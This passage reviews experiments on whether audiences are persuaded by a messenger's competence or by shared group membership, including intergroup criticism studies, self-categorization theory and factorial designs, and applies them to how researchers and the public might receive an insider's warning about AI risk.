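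In the last two of the five experiments, some participants could first protect the group by praising it for something unrelated to the criticism. These participants did not put extra effort into answering outsiders, as the others did. Praising the group gives no new information about what a critic knows or wants, so it should not have changed how a reader who was only weighing evidence responded to the outsider. This is the best support in these experiments for a motive beyond assessing credibility. But it concerns how hard people argue, and they can argue hard against a claim without believing it any less.

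The wish to protect the group can also count against its own members. Hornsey, de Bruijn and colleagues (2005), in *Keeping it in-house*, found that people judged in-group critics' choice of audience less appropriate when they criticised the group in front of outsiders. Some of Coxon's colleagues may have thought less of him for making his accusations in public rather than in a private meeting, although the setting made no difference to what he knew.

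### People with no group to protect

People outside a group also respond better to criticism of it when the critic is a member, which they should not do if the preference comes from defending one's own group. Adelman and Verkuyten (2019), in *Rules of engagement*, describe earlier studies in which British participants read criticism of Australians. They responded better when the critic was Australian than when the critic came from the United States, Canada or New Zealand.

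Thürmer and McCrea tried to defend the explanation based on identity. Their *Beyond motivated reasoning* (2018) had reported five experiments with 787 participants, in which group members paid more to punish a critic from outside the group than one from inside it. They reasoned that bystanders might say they disapproved of outside criticism because it breaks a social convention, but that only people who identified strongly with the criticised group would pay to act on their disapproval.

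Thürmer and McCrea (2021), in *Disentangling the intergroup sensitivity effect*, tested this in a large preregistered experiment. They varied whether the critic belonged to the criticised group and whether the participant did. Participants preferred insiders as critics in both cases, and the preference was stronger among bystanders, who did not belong to the criticised group, in behaviour as well as in ratings. Participants were also more sensitive to criticism of the other group than of their own. Thürmer and McCrea concluded, against their prediction, that the results favour a general norm that people should criticise only groups they belong to.

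They also argue that the classic studies of the effect were largely underpowered, with samples too small to reliably detect effects of a realistic size. The effect seems secure, since Thürmer and McCrea elsewhere report that two large studies, with 1,459 and 828 participants, confirmed it. The criticism is more damaging to the finding that a foreigner's experience made no difference. Small studies can easily miss a real benefit, so if Hornsey and Imani's samples were too small, experience may help outside critics a little.

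Adelman and Verkuyten's first study shows how much of the usual comparison the norm could explain. In the study, 808 ethnic Dutch participants read about a man in Gouda who had put up a poster about the reception of refugees. He had either a Dutch or a Middle Eastern name, and his poster blamed either the Dutch or the refugees. The table gives participants' average agreement with him on a seven-point scale.

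| | Poster blames the Dutch | Poster blames refugees |
|---|---|---|
| **Man with a Dutch name** | 3.75 | 2.96 |
| **Man with a Middle Eastern name** | 2.92 | 3.21 |

Experiments on intergroup sensitivity usually test only criticism of the participants' own group. In that condition, the Dutch critic leads by 0.83 points, which looks like a large effect of shared identity. Using all four cells, we can split that lead into two parts. Averaged over both posters, sharing the participants' ethnicity added 0.29 points. Criticising one's own side, whichever side that was, added 0.54. Nearly two-thirds of the apparent identity effect therefore did not depend on whether the critic belonged to the participants' group.

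The division is approximate. Adelman and Verkuyten described the man as born and raised in the Netherlands under either name, so the one with a Middle Eastern name was not a refugee, and some participants may not have seen him as criticising his own side. The 0.29 points also depended on participants' politics, since conservatives preferred the Dutch critic and liberals did not.

People may prefer internal critics for reasons beyond good manners. In their other two studies, Adelman and Verkuyten found that people thought internal critics more constructive and more expert than external ones. A man who blames his own side is speaking against his apparent interest, which gives a listener some reason to believe him even if she belongs to neither side. The bystander results therefore weaken the claim that people are protecting their group, but are consistent with the claim that they are judging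 credibility.

Coxon's readers outside the industry were in the position of these bystanders. They might have preferred his criticism to the same words from a professor of ethics because he was criticising his own industry. An experimenter who compared the two messengers in a public sample could easily attribute the whole difference to Coxon's technical expertise, when part of it came from his criticising his own side. Among machine-learning researchers, the same advantage could be mistaken for an effect of shared identity, because a colleague who criticises the field is both a fellow member and an internal critic.

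## The view that the group decides who counts as an expert

On a third view, people recognise expertise by standards they take from their group, so a listener who calls a messenger competent has to some extent already treated him as a fellow member. On the other two views, she can judge what he knows without first deciding whether he belongs to her group, and his membership is then either evidence about him or a reason to side with him.

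The view comes from *self-categorization theory*, which the psychologist John Turner and his colleagues developed in the 1980s to explain when people think of themselves as individuals and when as interchangeable members of a group. Turner applied it to persuasion in *Social Influence* (1991). *Bridging the Gap* (Oldmeadow, Collett and Little, 2008) summarises his account and uses it to explain why people listen to experts on subjects outside their expertise.

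### The argument step by step

The first premise is that people cannot directly check whether their beliefs are valid, so their confidence has to come from agreement with others. For example, a machine-learning researcher who expects AI to stay under control cannot look up the answer. She feels sure partly because people she respects think the same.

The second premise is that only some people's agreement counts. A person looks to those she regards as like herself in the respect that matters for the question, because she expects them to see what she sees. Their disagreement makes her uncertain and open to persuasion, but an outsider's does not, because she never expected to agree with him.

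Turner disagreed with Deutsch and Gerard, who thought that people turn to others when the facts are ambiguous. He thought that uncertainty comes from unexpected disagreement. Deutsch and Gerard's own line-matching task fits his account rather well, since it involved little ambiguity.

The third premise, that the group also decides which qualities make someone worth listening to, matters most for expertise. Oldmeadow and his colleagues describe an experiment he published in 2007 in which an older person influenced participants more than a younger one when the setting was a university group. When the setting was a group of undergraduates, the younger person had more influence, although the task was the same.

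If all three premises hold, perceived competence already contains shared identity. Machine-learning researchers may respect people who have trained large models, while risk analysts may respect people whose past forecasts came true. Each profession would then find more experts among its own members without seeing this as favouritism. The strong form of the conclusion is that no effect of expertise is free of shared identity.

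This would create a problem for both of the identity effects defined earlier, because both hold perceived competence fixed. The linear model needs another equation to show it. Let K be the messenger's credentials, and suppose that perceived competence depends on them and on membership:

C = j + k·K + m·M + n·K·M.

Suppose, using the same invented figures as before, that membership raises perceived competence by 0.4 on its scale from 0 to 1. That adds 2 points of persuasion directly and another 0.4 because competent people also seem more trustworthy. Neither identity effect would include these 2.4 points, so an analyst who held competence fixed would miss part of membership's effect.

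The equation also separates a weaker claim, that m or n is above zero and so membership adds to perceived competence, from a stronger one, that k is zero and so credentials count only if the listener sees the messenger as a member. Oldmeadow and colleagues cite McGarty, Haslam and colleagues (1994), among others, for the general finding that people are more easily persuaded by members of their own group. All three views predict this finding, so it doesn't support either claim in particular.

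### Expertise in one field, influence in another

Oldmeadow and colleagues made the weaker claim precise. Sociologists had long known that people with high status, such as senior military officers or the well educated, have more say in group decisions even when their status is irrelevant to the task. The usual explanation is that others expect them to be more able in general. Earlier researchers had assumed that group membership also raises these expectations, and they simply added its effect to that of status.

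Oldmeadow and colleagues proposed instead that the effect of shared identity depends on whether a person's ability is relevant to the task. If it is directly relevant, a listener needs no further reason to follow him. If his ability is in another domain, she has to assume that it carries over, and she is more willing to do so when they share an identity. A famous physicist who comments on economics should therefore impress other physicists more than he impresses economists.

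The first experiment tested how people respond when they are told directly how accurate someone else is. Sixty students estimated the chances of various events in Britain, such as a new novel selling more than 5,000 copies. Each was then told they had scored 72% for accuracy, and answered again while looking at another participant's answers. That participant had supposedly scored either 81% or 63%, and was either a smoker or a non-smoker who had just argued forcefully about banning smoking in pubs. On an index from –1 to 1, students moved 0.33 towards the better scorer's answers and 0.19 towards the worse scorer's. Whether the other person shared their smoking habits made no significant difference.

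The second experiment tested whether a partner's success at one task would sway people on an unrelated one. Sixty undergraduates at the University of Exeter scored 6 out of 25 on a first task and were told that their partner, who did not exist, had scored 22. In this task, half of them judged whether a pattern had more black or white squares, and the others guessed the meanings of words in an ancient language. All of them then compared black-and-white patterns with the partner, who disagreed with them on 20 of the 25 trials. The table shows how often they switched to the partner's answer when they disagreed.

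| | Partner with shared identity | Partner without shared identity |
|---|---|---|
| **Partner did better on patterns (relevant)** | 54% | 63% |
| **Partner did better on words (irrelevant)** | 52% | 36% |

When the partner's ability was relevant, a partner without shared identity was at least as influential as one with it. When the ability was irrelevant, shared identity raised influence by 16 percentage points. Students who shared an identity with their partner treated skill with ancient words as almost as good a reason to follow him as skill with patterns.

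The model that multiplies competence by trustworthiness predicted the opposite, that group membership would help the more competent messenger more. Both predictions can be right, because nobody in the Exeter experiment had reason to suspect the partner of lying. A listener who treats membership as evidence of *competence* would also behave much as these students did. A shared degree programme is weak evidence of a partner's skill at spotting patterns, but weak evidence matters more when she has no relevant score to go on.

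The experiment was small, with only about 15 students in each cell of the table. Students with shared identity had a partner on the same degree programme and also learned the partner's favourite band, food and film, while the others learned only a first name and a different degree programme. Oldmeadow and colleagues acknowledge that some of the 16 points may therefore come from students feeling that they knew their partner.

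A more serious difficulty for the theory is that shared identity did not affect how able the students said their partner was. They rated his ability with patterns at 77 out of 100 if he had done well on the relevant task and 60 if he had done well on the irrelevant one, whichever group he belonged to. If the group shapes who counts as an expert, it should have shaped these ratings too. Oldmeadow and colleagues reply that explicit questions are too crude to detect the effect. This has some support, because students with a like-minded partner also didn't report being influenced more, although their choices showed that they were. But if the reply is right, ratings of competence can't be used as evidence for the theory either.

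A warning about superintelligence requires the kind of leap that Oldmeadow and colleagues had in mind, from authority on one subject to authority on another. Their model implies that fellow researchers would extend Jacob Coxon's authority on pretraining to the question of control more readily than outsiders would, so belonging to the group should help him more on control than on the pace of progress.

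### Whether the group bears on the issue

The theory also implies that the group has to be relevant to the question. A professor may think of herself as a professor when she argues with students about grades, but is unlikely to when she argues with them about training dogs. In *Selective Self-Categorization*, Wyer (2010) tested whether people favour messages from their own group only on issues relevant to that group.

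In the first of two studies, 95 Republican and Democratic students at the University of Illinois read an argument from their own party or the other one. The argument was for or against either legalising euthanasia, which Wyer expected the students to see as a party matter, or lengthening a degree from four years to five. The students then gave their own views on a scale from –3 to 3. After an argument for euthanasia, average support was 1.69 if the argument came from their own party and –0.88 if it came from the other. After an argument against it, average support was 0.00 if the argument came from their own party and 1.75 if it came from the other. In both cases, students agreed more with the argument when it came from their own party. On the length of degrees, the party made no significant difference.

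The same study contains better evidence than Oldmeadow's that identity affects perceived competence. Wyer asked students how knowledgeable each party was on the issue. Averaged over the two positions, they rated their own party about 1.6 points above the other on euthanasia, which divided the parties, but only about 0.2 points above it on degrees. They did not, then, think the other party ignorant in general. However, they gave these ratings after reading the argument, so the ratings may partly reflect what they thought of it. Wyer also combined these ratings with ratings of trustworthiness and of the argument, and found that the combined ratings did not statistically account for the students' views.

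Because euthanasia and the length of degrees differ in many ways besides their relevance to party politics, Wyer kept the issue the same in her second study and changed the group. She gave students at the University of California, Santa Barbara, an argument about offshore oil drilling from one of the two parties or from one of two universities, and analysed the answers of 196 of them. On a scale from 0 to 6, support for drilling after a favourable argument was 4.03 if the students' own party had made it and 3.11 if the other party had. After an unfavourable argument, support was 1.02 if their own party had made it and 1.76 if the other party had, a difference just short of statistical significance. Whether the argument came from their own university or another one made no difference.

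To check whether parties were simply more credible than universities on drilling, Wyer asked 40 other students, who rated the two kinds of group about equally. But credibility could still explain her result, because the result depends on whether students believed their own party more than the *opposing* one. Students also expected to agree with their own party on environmental questions, and with students at their own university on academic ones. People who want advice from those who share their values would show the same pattern without any change in how they think of themselves.

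Oldmeadow's and Wyer's results are also hard to combine into a single rule. A degree programme is as irrelevant to comparing patterns as a university is to oil drilling, yet in Exeter a shared degree programme increased a partner's influence. The Exeter students were working as a team with someone who had outperformed them, while Wyer's were reading an essay by an organisation, and either difference might matter.

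For warnings about AI, which group is relevant depends on the messenger's claim. Machine-learning researchers are an obviously relevant group if the claim is that models will soon write most of the code for their successors. They are less clearly relevant if the claim is that a 1% risk of extinction is too high, because a reader may then think of herself first as a parent or a citizen.

### The same credentials and opposite verdicts

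In *Cultural Cognition of Scientific Consensus* (2011), Dan Kahan, Hank Jenkins-Smith and Donald Braman produced the best-known evidence that groups disagree about who is an expert. They showed some 1,500 American adults profiles of invented scientists with doctorates and professorships from elite universities. Each scientist had written a book on climate change, the disposal of nuclear waste, or laws that let people carry concealed handguns. For each scientist, they randomly assigned participants to read an extract in which he called the risk either high or low, then asked whether he was a trustworthy and knowledgeable expert.

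Participants were more likely to call a climate scientist an expert when his position suited their cultural outlook. Kahan and colleagues compared people who favour hierarchy and individual enterprise with people who favour equality and collective responsibility. When the scientist described the danger as established, the second group were more likely than the first to call him an expert, by over 70 percentage points. When he described the evidence as unsettled, the first group were more likely to call him one, by over 50 points.

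A credential therefore did not give the scientist a fixed amount of perceived expertise. But the experiment falls short of showing that group membership decides who counts as an expert. Participants never learned which group the scientist belonged to and could only guess it from his conclusion. An outlook is also not the same as a group. Kahan wrote on the Cultural Cognition Project's website that few people define themselves by ideological groups, and that political and cultural outlooks are a rough indicator of the ties that do define them. The single question also combined knowledge with trustworthiness, so participants who thought the scientist was well informed but dishonest could not say so.

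Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, raised a broader objection to experiments of this type. Researchers commonly describe the same methods as reaching either a welcome or an unwelcome conclusion, or attribute the same information to a friendly or a hostile party, as Wyer did. For either design to show that group loyalty distorts reasoning, switching the conclusion or the party must change nothing else that affects people's answers, but Tappin and colleagues argue that it often does change something else.

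One of them is how well the conclusion fits what people already believed. Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2023) point out in *Reasoning about climate change* that partisans differ in their prior beliefs about the world as well as in their loyalties. A listener with no group loyalty could therefore doubt a scientist simply because he contradicts her beliefs.

This effect can be large in the simple model of alarms. A reader who is 90% sure that a danger is real, and 72% sure that the scientist warning of it is reliable, becomes 82% sure of his reliability after the warning. The reader in the earlier example also began at 72% but gave the danger only a 10% chance, and fell to 34%. If the scientist denies the danger instead, the first reader falls to 34% and the second rises to 82%. In both cases their trust in him ends up 48 points apart, although neither has thought about groups.

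So we can infer little about the cause of the gap in Kahan's experiment from its size. If people call someone an expert when they think he is more likely to be reliable than not, every reader of the first kind would accept the scientist who warns, and every reader of the second kind would reject him. *Evidence can change partisan minds but less so in hostile contexts* (2025) reviews the wider evidence and also concludes that earlier work does not justify claims of pervasive partisan bias.

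A supporter of self-categorization theory could reply by asking where the prior beliefs came from. Few Americans have measured the climate for themselves. If a reader is sure that the danger is exaggerated because everyone she trusts has told her so, her group has influenced whom she now calls an expert, even if her own reasoning is impeccable. This reply explains well how the disagreement arose, but it does not show that she judges the scientist by his group membership. If she goes by her prior beliefs, she should accept an outsider who agrees with her and doubt a fellow member who does not. To find out, an experimenter would have to measure people's beliefs beforehand, as Bago and colleagues did, and state the scientist's group and his position separately.

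When the warning is about AI, a researcher who already fears superintelligence may therefore call Coxon an expert, while one who does not may call him a crank, even though both belong to his profession. Their disagreement could look like a dispute over who really belongs to the field when it is mostly about AI.

### Why an experimenter can still separate them

The strong conclusion does not follow from the three premises alone. Even if membership affects perceived competence, and perceived competence affects whom people regard as a member, an experimenter can still control one of them. The pressure of a gas depends on its temperature, but a chemist can change the pressure by squeezing the container while a water bath keeps the temperature constant. Similarly, researchers can show people a messenger's track record without changing his group.

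Oldmeadow and colleagues did this in their first experiment. A partner who scored 81% had more influence than one who scored 63%, whether or not the partner shared the student's smoking habits, so k in the equation was above zero. They accept that people with relevant knowledge can be influential in their own domain whatever their group. In their theory, shared identity is necessary only for influence beyond what a person is known to be good at.

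People may judge a record unfairly even when they can see it. In *Epistemic spillovers*, participants who had the chance to learn how well others sorted shapes still wrongly believed that those who shared their politics were better at it. An experimenter who gives an insider and an outsider identical records may therefore find that the audience rates the insider as more competent. She can then improve the outsider's record until the audience rates the two as equally competent. The size of that improvement would measure how much shared identity affected perceived competence.

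The students probably accepted the scores only because they and the experimenter already agreed on what accuracy was, and a group with other standards might have ignored the scores. This limits how far the result extends to other audiences, but it does not support the strong conclusion. Every student shared the same standard, so it cannot explain why the better scorer had more influence.

This limit is a bigger problem for superintelligence than for guessing the sales of novels, because nobody has a track record of predicting whether people can control a system that does not yet exist. An experimenter can only show the audience a messenger's record on something else. Correct predictions of elections might impress forecasters, while having built a well-known model might impress machine-learning researchers. Before she can vary competence, the experimenter has to find out which record her audience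 would accept as relevant to the danger.

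## What happens when competence and membership are varied independently

An experimenter comparing the three views needs messengers with every combination of competence and membership, including less common ones such as well-informed outsiders and ignorant colleagues. Researchers have created such sets in shops, schools and online games, but hardly ever for warnings.

### Reading a factorial design

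A *factorial design* varies two or more attributes independently, so that every combination occurs. With two attributes at two levels each, there are four messengers, and the experimenter randomly assigns each participant to one. The *main effect* of an attribute is its average effect across the levels of the other. An *interaction* means that the effect of one attribute depends on the level of the other, and its size is the difference between the first attribute's effects at the two levels of the second.

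In the earlier invented figures, membership added 4 points whether or not the messenger was competent, so its main effect was 4 and the interaction was zero. Suppose instead that the competent member moves readers by 14 points, the competent outsider by 8, and each incompetent messenger by 4. Membership now adds 6 points for competent messengers and nothing for incompetent ones. Its main effect is the average of the two, 3 points, which is wrong for both groups, and the interaction is the difference between them, 6 points.

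Interactions are harder to measure than main effects. If each messenger has n readers, and readers' answers have standard deviation s, the standard error of a main effect is s/√n. A main effect is the average of two differences, while an interaction is one difference minus the other, which doubles the standard error to 2s/√n. The experimenter therefore needs four times as many readers to measure an interaction as precisely as a main effect, and sixteen times as many to detect an interaction half as large as the main effect.

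Whether competence and membership interact can also depend on the scale used to measure agreement. Suppose membership raises agreement from 10% to 20% for a novice and from 50% to 69% for an expert. The expert's gain is almost twice as large in percentage points, but membership multiplies the odds of agreement by about 2.25 for both. A crossover, in which membership helps one messenger and harms the other, remains under any rescaling that keeps the order of the scores.

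### What each view predicts

If membership is evidence of the messenger's honesty, it helps experts most, as it did for the Bayesian reader. If it is evidence of his competence, it helps most when the listener knows little else about him. In both cases, membership should matter less when she can see for herself whether he is right.

If people agree with colleagues in order to belong, membership should help novices as well as experts, since agreeing pleases the group whatever the messenger knows. In the simplest case, competence and membership would each have a main effect, with no interaction. If people are protecting the group from criticism, an outsider's expertise may not help, as Hornsey and Imani found with foreign critics of Australia.

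In its strong form, the view that a group decides who is an expert implies that credentials help only messengers who belong to the group. Oldmeadow and colleagues' model predicts nearly the opposite when a messenger's skill is directly relevant to the task.

If expertise helps members more than outsiders, all three views can explain it, so two narrower comparisons are more useful. If an ignorant member has no more influence than an ignorant outsider, a simple wish to belong is probably not at work. If expertise increases an outsider's influence, the effect of credentials does not depend entirely on membership.

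### Salesmen and contraceptive advice

Some of the earliest factorial experiments concerned selling. Woodside and Davenport (1974), in *The Effect of Salesman Similarity and Expertise on Consumer Purchasing Behavior*, varied whether a shop salesman seemed to share the customer's taste in music and whether he seemed to understand the product. Both made customers more likely to buy, and expertise made the larger difference. Busch and Wilson (1976), in *An Experimental Analysis of a Salesman's Expert and Referent Bases of Social Power*, compared expert and referent power, two kinds of power that French and Raven had distinguished, and found expert power generally more effective.

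These results show that expertise can matter more than similarity, but not that it usually does. The size of each effect depends on how much the experimenter varies each attribute, and nobody can say how much product knowledge is equivalent to a shared taste in music. A purchase is also an ambiguous measure of persuasion, because a customer may buy something cheap from a pleasant salesman without believing much of what he said.

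The ranking was reversed in a study of contraceptive advice. Cantor, Alfonso and Zillmann (1976) recorded an interview in which a woman recommended the intrauterine device (IUD). They made eight versions, varying whether she was close to the listeners in age, whether she had used the device herself, and whether she had medical expertise, but kept the facts and opinions the same. Each college student heard one version and later answered a supposedly unrelated questionnaire.

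Students who heard from a woman about their own age said they were more likely to choose an IUD. Those who heard from a user tended to rate it as more effective, but this difference fell just short of statistical significance. Medical expertise had no significant effect on any rating. A student could reasonably think that a woman of her own age was better evidence of whether the device would suit her, so the age effect could occur without any loyalty to young people. The abstract doesn't give averages for any of the eight versions, so it is unclear whether expertise made no difference or only a small one.

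The design separates personal experience from formal training, two sources of competence that most experiments combine. When an expert is described as having both, the experimenter can't tell which one the audience valued. The distinction also applies to warnings about AI, since the engineers who have built large models and the analysts who have studied their risks may be different people.

### Experts who helped only their own group

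Kane, Argote and Levine (2005), in *Knowledge transfer between groups via personnel rotation*, studied how groups respond to a newcomer who does a job differently. They varied whether the newcomer and the group shared a larger identity, and whether the newcomer's routine was better or worse than the group's. Groups were more likely to adopt a better routine from a newcomer who shared their identity, and the routine's quality mattered less when the newcomer did not.

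This result does not fit well with the idea that people simply go along with their own side. On her web page about knowledge transfer, Aimée Kane contrasts her own "mindful" account with what she describes as the earlier dominant view, that shared identity leads people to adopt a fellow member's opinions blindly. A group that followed blindly would have adopted a bad routine as readily as a good one. But the experiment varied the quality of the newcomer's method, which is part of the message, rather than what the group believed about his competence.

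In *Unlocking Knowledge Transfer Potential* (2010), Kane varied how easily a group could see the merits of a newcomer's routine. Shared identity increased adoption when the merits were hidden, and its effect depended on how easy they were to see. Someone who treats membership as evidence that a method is good should behave this way, because she needs that evidence less when she can inspect the method. However, someone prejudiced against outsiders might also accept their method when it is obviously better.

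*Being One Of Us* (Rascle, Charrier and colleagues, 2019) describes French experiments that varied the messenger's own expertise. In the first, 129 pupils with an average age of 12.5 threw six sticky balls at a target. A physical education teacher then told each pupil that the result reflected things the pupil could change, such as effort or strategy. The teacher was either the pupils' usual one or a stranger from another school, and claimed either to be a specialist in the task or not to be one. The pupils then threw again. The analysis included only the 122 who thought their first attempt was a failure.

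In the second experiment, 120 undergraduates watched 80 images, each shown for a fifth of a second, and counted those of one sport. The same man gave all the feedback. Some students had first met him that day as their course instructor, while others believed he was visiting from a rival university. Before the second attempt, Rascle and colleagues asked the students how confident they were of improving. They analysed data from 106 of the students. The table shows average improvement, measured as the fall in total distance from the target or in percentage error.

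| Source of the feedback | Throwing: improvement (cm) | Counting: improvement (percentage points) | Confidence in improving at counting (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **In-group, expert** | 19.7 | 31.1 | 67 |
| **In-group, not expert** | 1.6 | 17.3 | 47 |
| **Out-group, expert** | 6.9 | 19.4 | 56 |
| **Out-group, not expert** | 6.0 | 26.5 | 56 |

The expert from the participants' own group did best in every column. The non-expert from that group did worst, behind even the non-expert outsider, which a wish to belong does not easily explain. Expertise gave outsiders no clear advantage. This pattern fits the strong claim that credentials count only for members. It doesn't fit Oldmeadow and colleagues' model, because the claimed expertise was in the task the participants were doing.

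But participants did recognise the outsider's expertise. In both experiments they rated self-described experts as more expert than non-experts, and the difference did not depend significantly on group membership. In the equation for perceived competence, k was above zero and there was no sign of n. If outsiders' expertise went unused, this happened after participants had recognised it. Rascle and colleagues suggest that people pay more attention to members of their own group, and therefore to features such as their expertise.

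The first experiment is weak evidence for this. The interaction between expertise and membership in their effect on improvement was not statistically significant (p = 0.094). When the researchers analysed only the second set of throws, the interaction was significant at about 22 cm, but the data are compatible with anything from about 3 to 40 cm. The pupils also already knew the in-group teacher. They may have been discouraged to hear their regular teacher admit to knowing little about the task, whereas they had no expectations of a stranger.

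The second experiment avoided most of that problem by using one man for both roles, and the interaction in improvement was clearly significant (p = 0.002). However, before the feedback, students who would hear from the in-group non-expert had 38% error, compared with 44% for those who would hear from the in-group expert, so they had less room to improve. His expertise cannot have caused this difference, because students had not yet heard about it. Such differences in starting scores accounted for almost 9 of the nearly 21 points of the interaction in improvement.

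Membership also changed how expert the instructor seemed. On a 100-point scale, students rated his expertise at 69 when he belonged to their university and 56 when he did not. This 13-point gap was slightly larger than the gap between the self-described expert and non-expert. Ratings calculated from the reported averages were about 64 for the in-group non-expert and 62 for the out-group expert. These two are the closest available match on perceived competence, and students who heard them improved by similar amounts, 17 and 19 points respectively. The comparison shows no sign that shared identity had an effect beyond perceived competence, but it is rough because the groups' starting scores differed. Students rated the instructor after their second attempt, so some may have credited him with their own success.

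### Competence shown by results

Rascle's teachers only claimed to be specialists, but in *Epistemic spillovers*, Joseph Marks and colleagues let people see how accurate their advisers were. American online workers guessed which coloured shapes were "blaps", a category with no underlying rule, and also answered political questions. After each answer, they saw the response of one of four computer programs presented as earlier participants. Two programs agreed with the worker on 80% of the political questions and two on 20%. Within each pair, one program classified 80% of the shapes correctly and the other 50%, no better than chance.

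The workers then chose whose answers to see for new shapes and could change their own answers afterwards, knowing that a bonus depended on their performance. The table shows results from two experiments, with 97 and 101 people in the choice stage. The main analysis of changed answers included only the 70 and 75 people who had consulted every adviser at least once.

| Adviser | How often chosen: first, second experiment | How often workers changed their answer after a disagreement: first, second |
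|---|---|---|
| **Similar politics, accurate** | 33%, 33% | 62%, 58% |
| **Similar politics, at chance** | 30%, 27% | 57%, 45% |
| **Different politics, accurate** | 24%, 23% | 58%, 52% |
| **Different politics, at chance** | 13%, 18% | 42%, 41% |

Unlike in Rascle's experiments, accuracy made workers more willing to change their answers for a politically different adviser, by 16 points in the first experiment and 11 in the second. This counts against the claim that credentials work only for members. For a politically similar adviser, accuracy added 5 points in the first experiment and 13 in the second. The interaction between accuracy and political similarity was borderline in the first experiment, in the opposite direction to Rascle's, and absent in the second. The main effects of accuracy and similarity were more stable than the interaction.

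Of the two advisers who performed at chance, the one with similar politics also had more influence. A wish to agree with one's own side would be enough to explain this, but the workers also thought he was better at the task. They rated his competence at 69 out of 100 in the first experiment and 67 in the second, compared with 56 and 58 for the chance-level adviser with different politics. They even rated him above the accurate adviser with different politics, whose ratings were 63 and 62.

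Two features of the design favoured similarity. Political agreement differed by 60 percentage points between advisers, while accuracy differed by only 30. To continue, workers also had to pass a test on which advisers were more similar to them, but they were not tested on which were accurate. The test excluded 57 of 154 people in the first experiment and 85 of 186 in the second. The remaining workers had therefore paid close attention to politics, and perhaps less attention to shapes.

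Children can give accuracy more weight than accent when mistakes are obvious. In *Accuracy Trumps Accent in Children's Endorsement of Object Labels* (Corriveau, Kinzler and Harris, 2013), preschoolers heard names for unfamiliar objects from a speaker with a native accent and one with a foreign accent. At first they preferred the native speaker's names. After one speaker had named familiar objects correctly and the other wrongly, four- and five-year-olds preferred the accurate speaker, whatever the accent. A child who knows what a ball is called notices an error immediately, whereas the workers sorting shapes had to keep a mental tally for four advisers. Kane's finding about hidden merits is consistent with this.

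### Competence and membership on opposite sides

Frey, Flache and colleagues (2024), in *Who influences lower-status individuals more*, tested competence against shared membership. They recruited 592 white Americans aged 30 to 50 who had no education beyond high school. On five critical questions, each participant saw opposite answers from two earlier respondents, one with a similar education and one with at least a bachelor's degree. In a separate test, people in the same category as the participants had expected the graduates to be better at factual versions of these questions.

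Some participants answered factual questions, such as how much the budget of the US National Park Service had grown. Others answered opinion questions, such as whether that growth was a problem. On factual questions, 63% of answers matched the graduate's. On opinion questions, 51% did, which was not significantly different from an even split.

The experiment can show which attribute had more influence, but not how much either had alone, because no participant saw a graduate from the in-group or a less educated member of an out-group. On questions of fact, participants favored education over membership by 13 percentage points above an even split. Education could have had a 13-point effect and membership none, or a 20-point effect that membership reduced by 7. On opinions, the two attributes may have cancelled out, or participants may have ignored both respondents. Frey and colleagues think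 the second explanation is unlikely, but they acknowledge that the design can't rule it out. They recommend adding a baseline in which participants see no information about education.

Participants also identified only weakly with their in-group. Only 17% felt attached to people with low education, and as many felt attached to people with high education. Machine-learning researchers probably identify more strongly with their profession, so they might side with a colleague more often than these participants sided with people of their own education. Still, participants who felt closer to the less educated were no more likely to follow them.

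Degrees are also a rough sign of competence. A graduate may know nothing about park budgets, and people may follow graduates because they defer to status rather than because they think graduates know more. Frey and colleagues suggest replacing or supplementing the degrees with scores on a relevant test, which would make the design more like that of Marks and colleagues.

### Similar people and fellow members

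Several of these experiments varied similarity rather than shared identity. A customer who learns that a salesman likes the same records may like him more without seeing the two of them as members of the same group.

The experiments differ in how closely they test shared identity. Busch and Wilson's referent power concerns a tie to a particular person. Cantor and colleagues varied closeness in age, which may or may not have made students think of the speaker as one of them. Marks and colleagues represented each adviser with an animal photograph and never stated the adviser's party, though workers could have guessed it from the political answers. Rascle's second experiment comes closer to testing shared identity, because the instructor's university was the main thing that changed.

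A machine-learning researcher might have a colleague who disagrees with her about everything to do with risk, and know a risk analyst outside the field who shares almost all of her opinions. She should rate the analyst as more competent if similar opinions make an adviser seem competent, but the colleague if shared professional identity does. Experiments cannot separate these two effects when the in-group messenger also shares the participant's opinions.

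The problem is worse for a warning, because readers can tell from the message itself how similar the messenger's opinions are to their own. In the shape task, the advisers' answers about shapes gave no indication of their politics.

### From simple tasks to catastrophic risk

The experiments on sales, sport and shape-sorting are better evidence of which effects are possible than of how large they would be for AI. In each setting, the listener loses little by following bad advice. Marks's workers expected a bonus of between $2.50 and $7.50, while a researcher who accepts Coxon's warning may conclude that she should leave her job. That gives her more reason to think carefully, but also more reason to find the warning unwelcome. These experiments can't show which would have the stronger effect, because none involved an accusation against the participants' own profession.

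The outcomes also differ. Encouragement from a trusted teacher may help a pupil throw better by making her try harder, without changing her mind about anything. Her confidence that she will improve is closer to a belief, but in the counting experiment it did not explain who improved. Likewise, a warning can motivate someone who already accepts the danger, which is different from persuading a sceptic that the danger exists.

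A warning that AI will cause a catastrophe makes a factual claim, but unlike the answers to Frey's questions, it can't be looked up. In this respect it is more like Kane's routine with hidden merits, so membership could matter more, and competence may not outweigh it as Frey's results might suggest. A claim that companies are taking an unacceptable risk is partly an opinion, and Frey found no advantage for the more competent source on opinions. One message can contain both kinds of claim, as Coxon's did, so an experimenter should ask about them separately.

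Rankings such as "expertise matters more than similarity" are the least likely findings to carry over to AI warnings, because they depend on which salesman, score or degree the experimenter chose. The effect of similarity and membership on perceived competence is more likely to carry over, because an audience for AI warnings has even less evidence of competence than Marks's workers had.

The table compares the experiments.

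| Experiment | Competence | Membership or similarity | Result | Main problem for separating them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woodside and Davenport | Salesman's knowledge of the product | Taste in music | Both increased sales, expertise more | Similarity is not group membership, and a sale is not a belief |
| Busch and Wilson | Salesman's expert power | Referent power | Expertise generally more effective | Identification with a person, not a group |
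| Cantor and colleagues | Medical expertise; use of the device | Closeness in age | Age affected choice; medical expertise had no significant effect | A peer may be better evidence of what suits the listener |
| Kane, Argote and Levine | Quality of a newcomer's routine | Shared larger identity | Quality mattered more with shared identity | Quality belonged to the message, not the messenger |
| Rascle and colleagues, throwing | Teacher's own claim | Own teacher or a stranger | Clear improvement only with the in-group expert | Familiarity; uncertain interaction |
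| Rascle and colleagues, counting | Instructor's own claim | Own or rival university | In-group expert did best | Unequal starting scores; membership raised perceived expertise |
| *Epistemic spillovers* | Visible accuracy, 80% or 50% | Political agreement, 80% or 20% | Both increased influence; no stable interaction | Similarity raised perceived competence |
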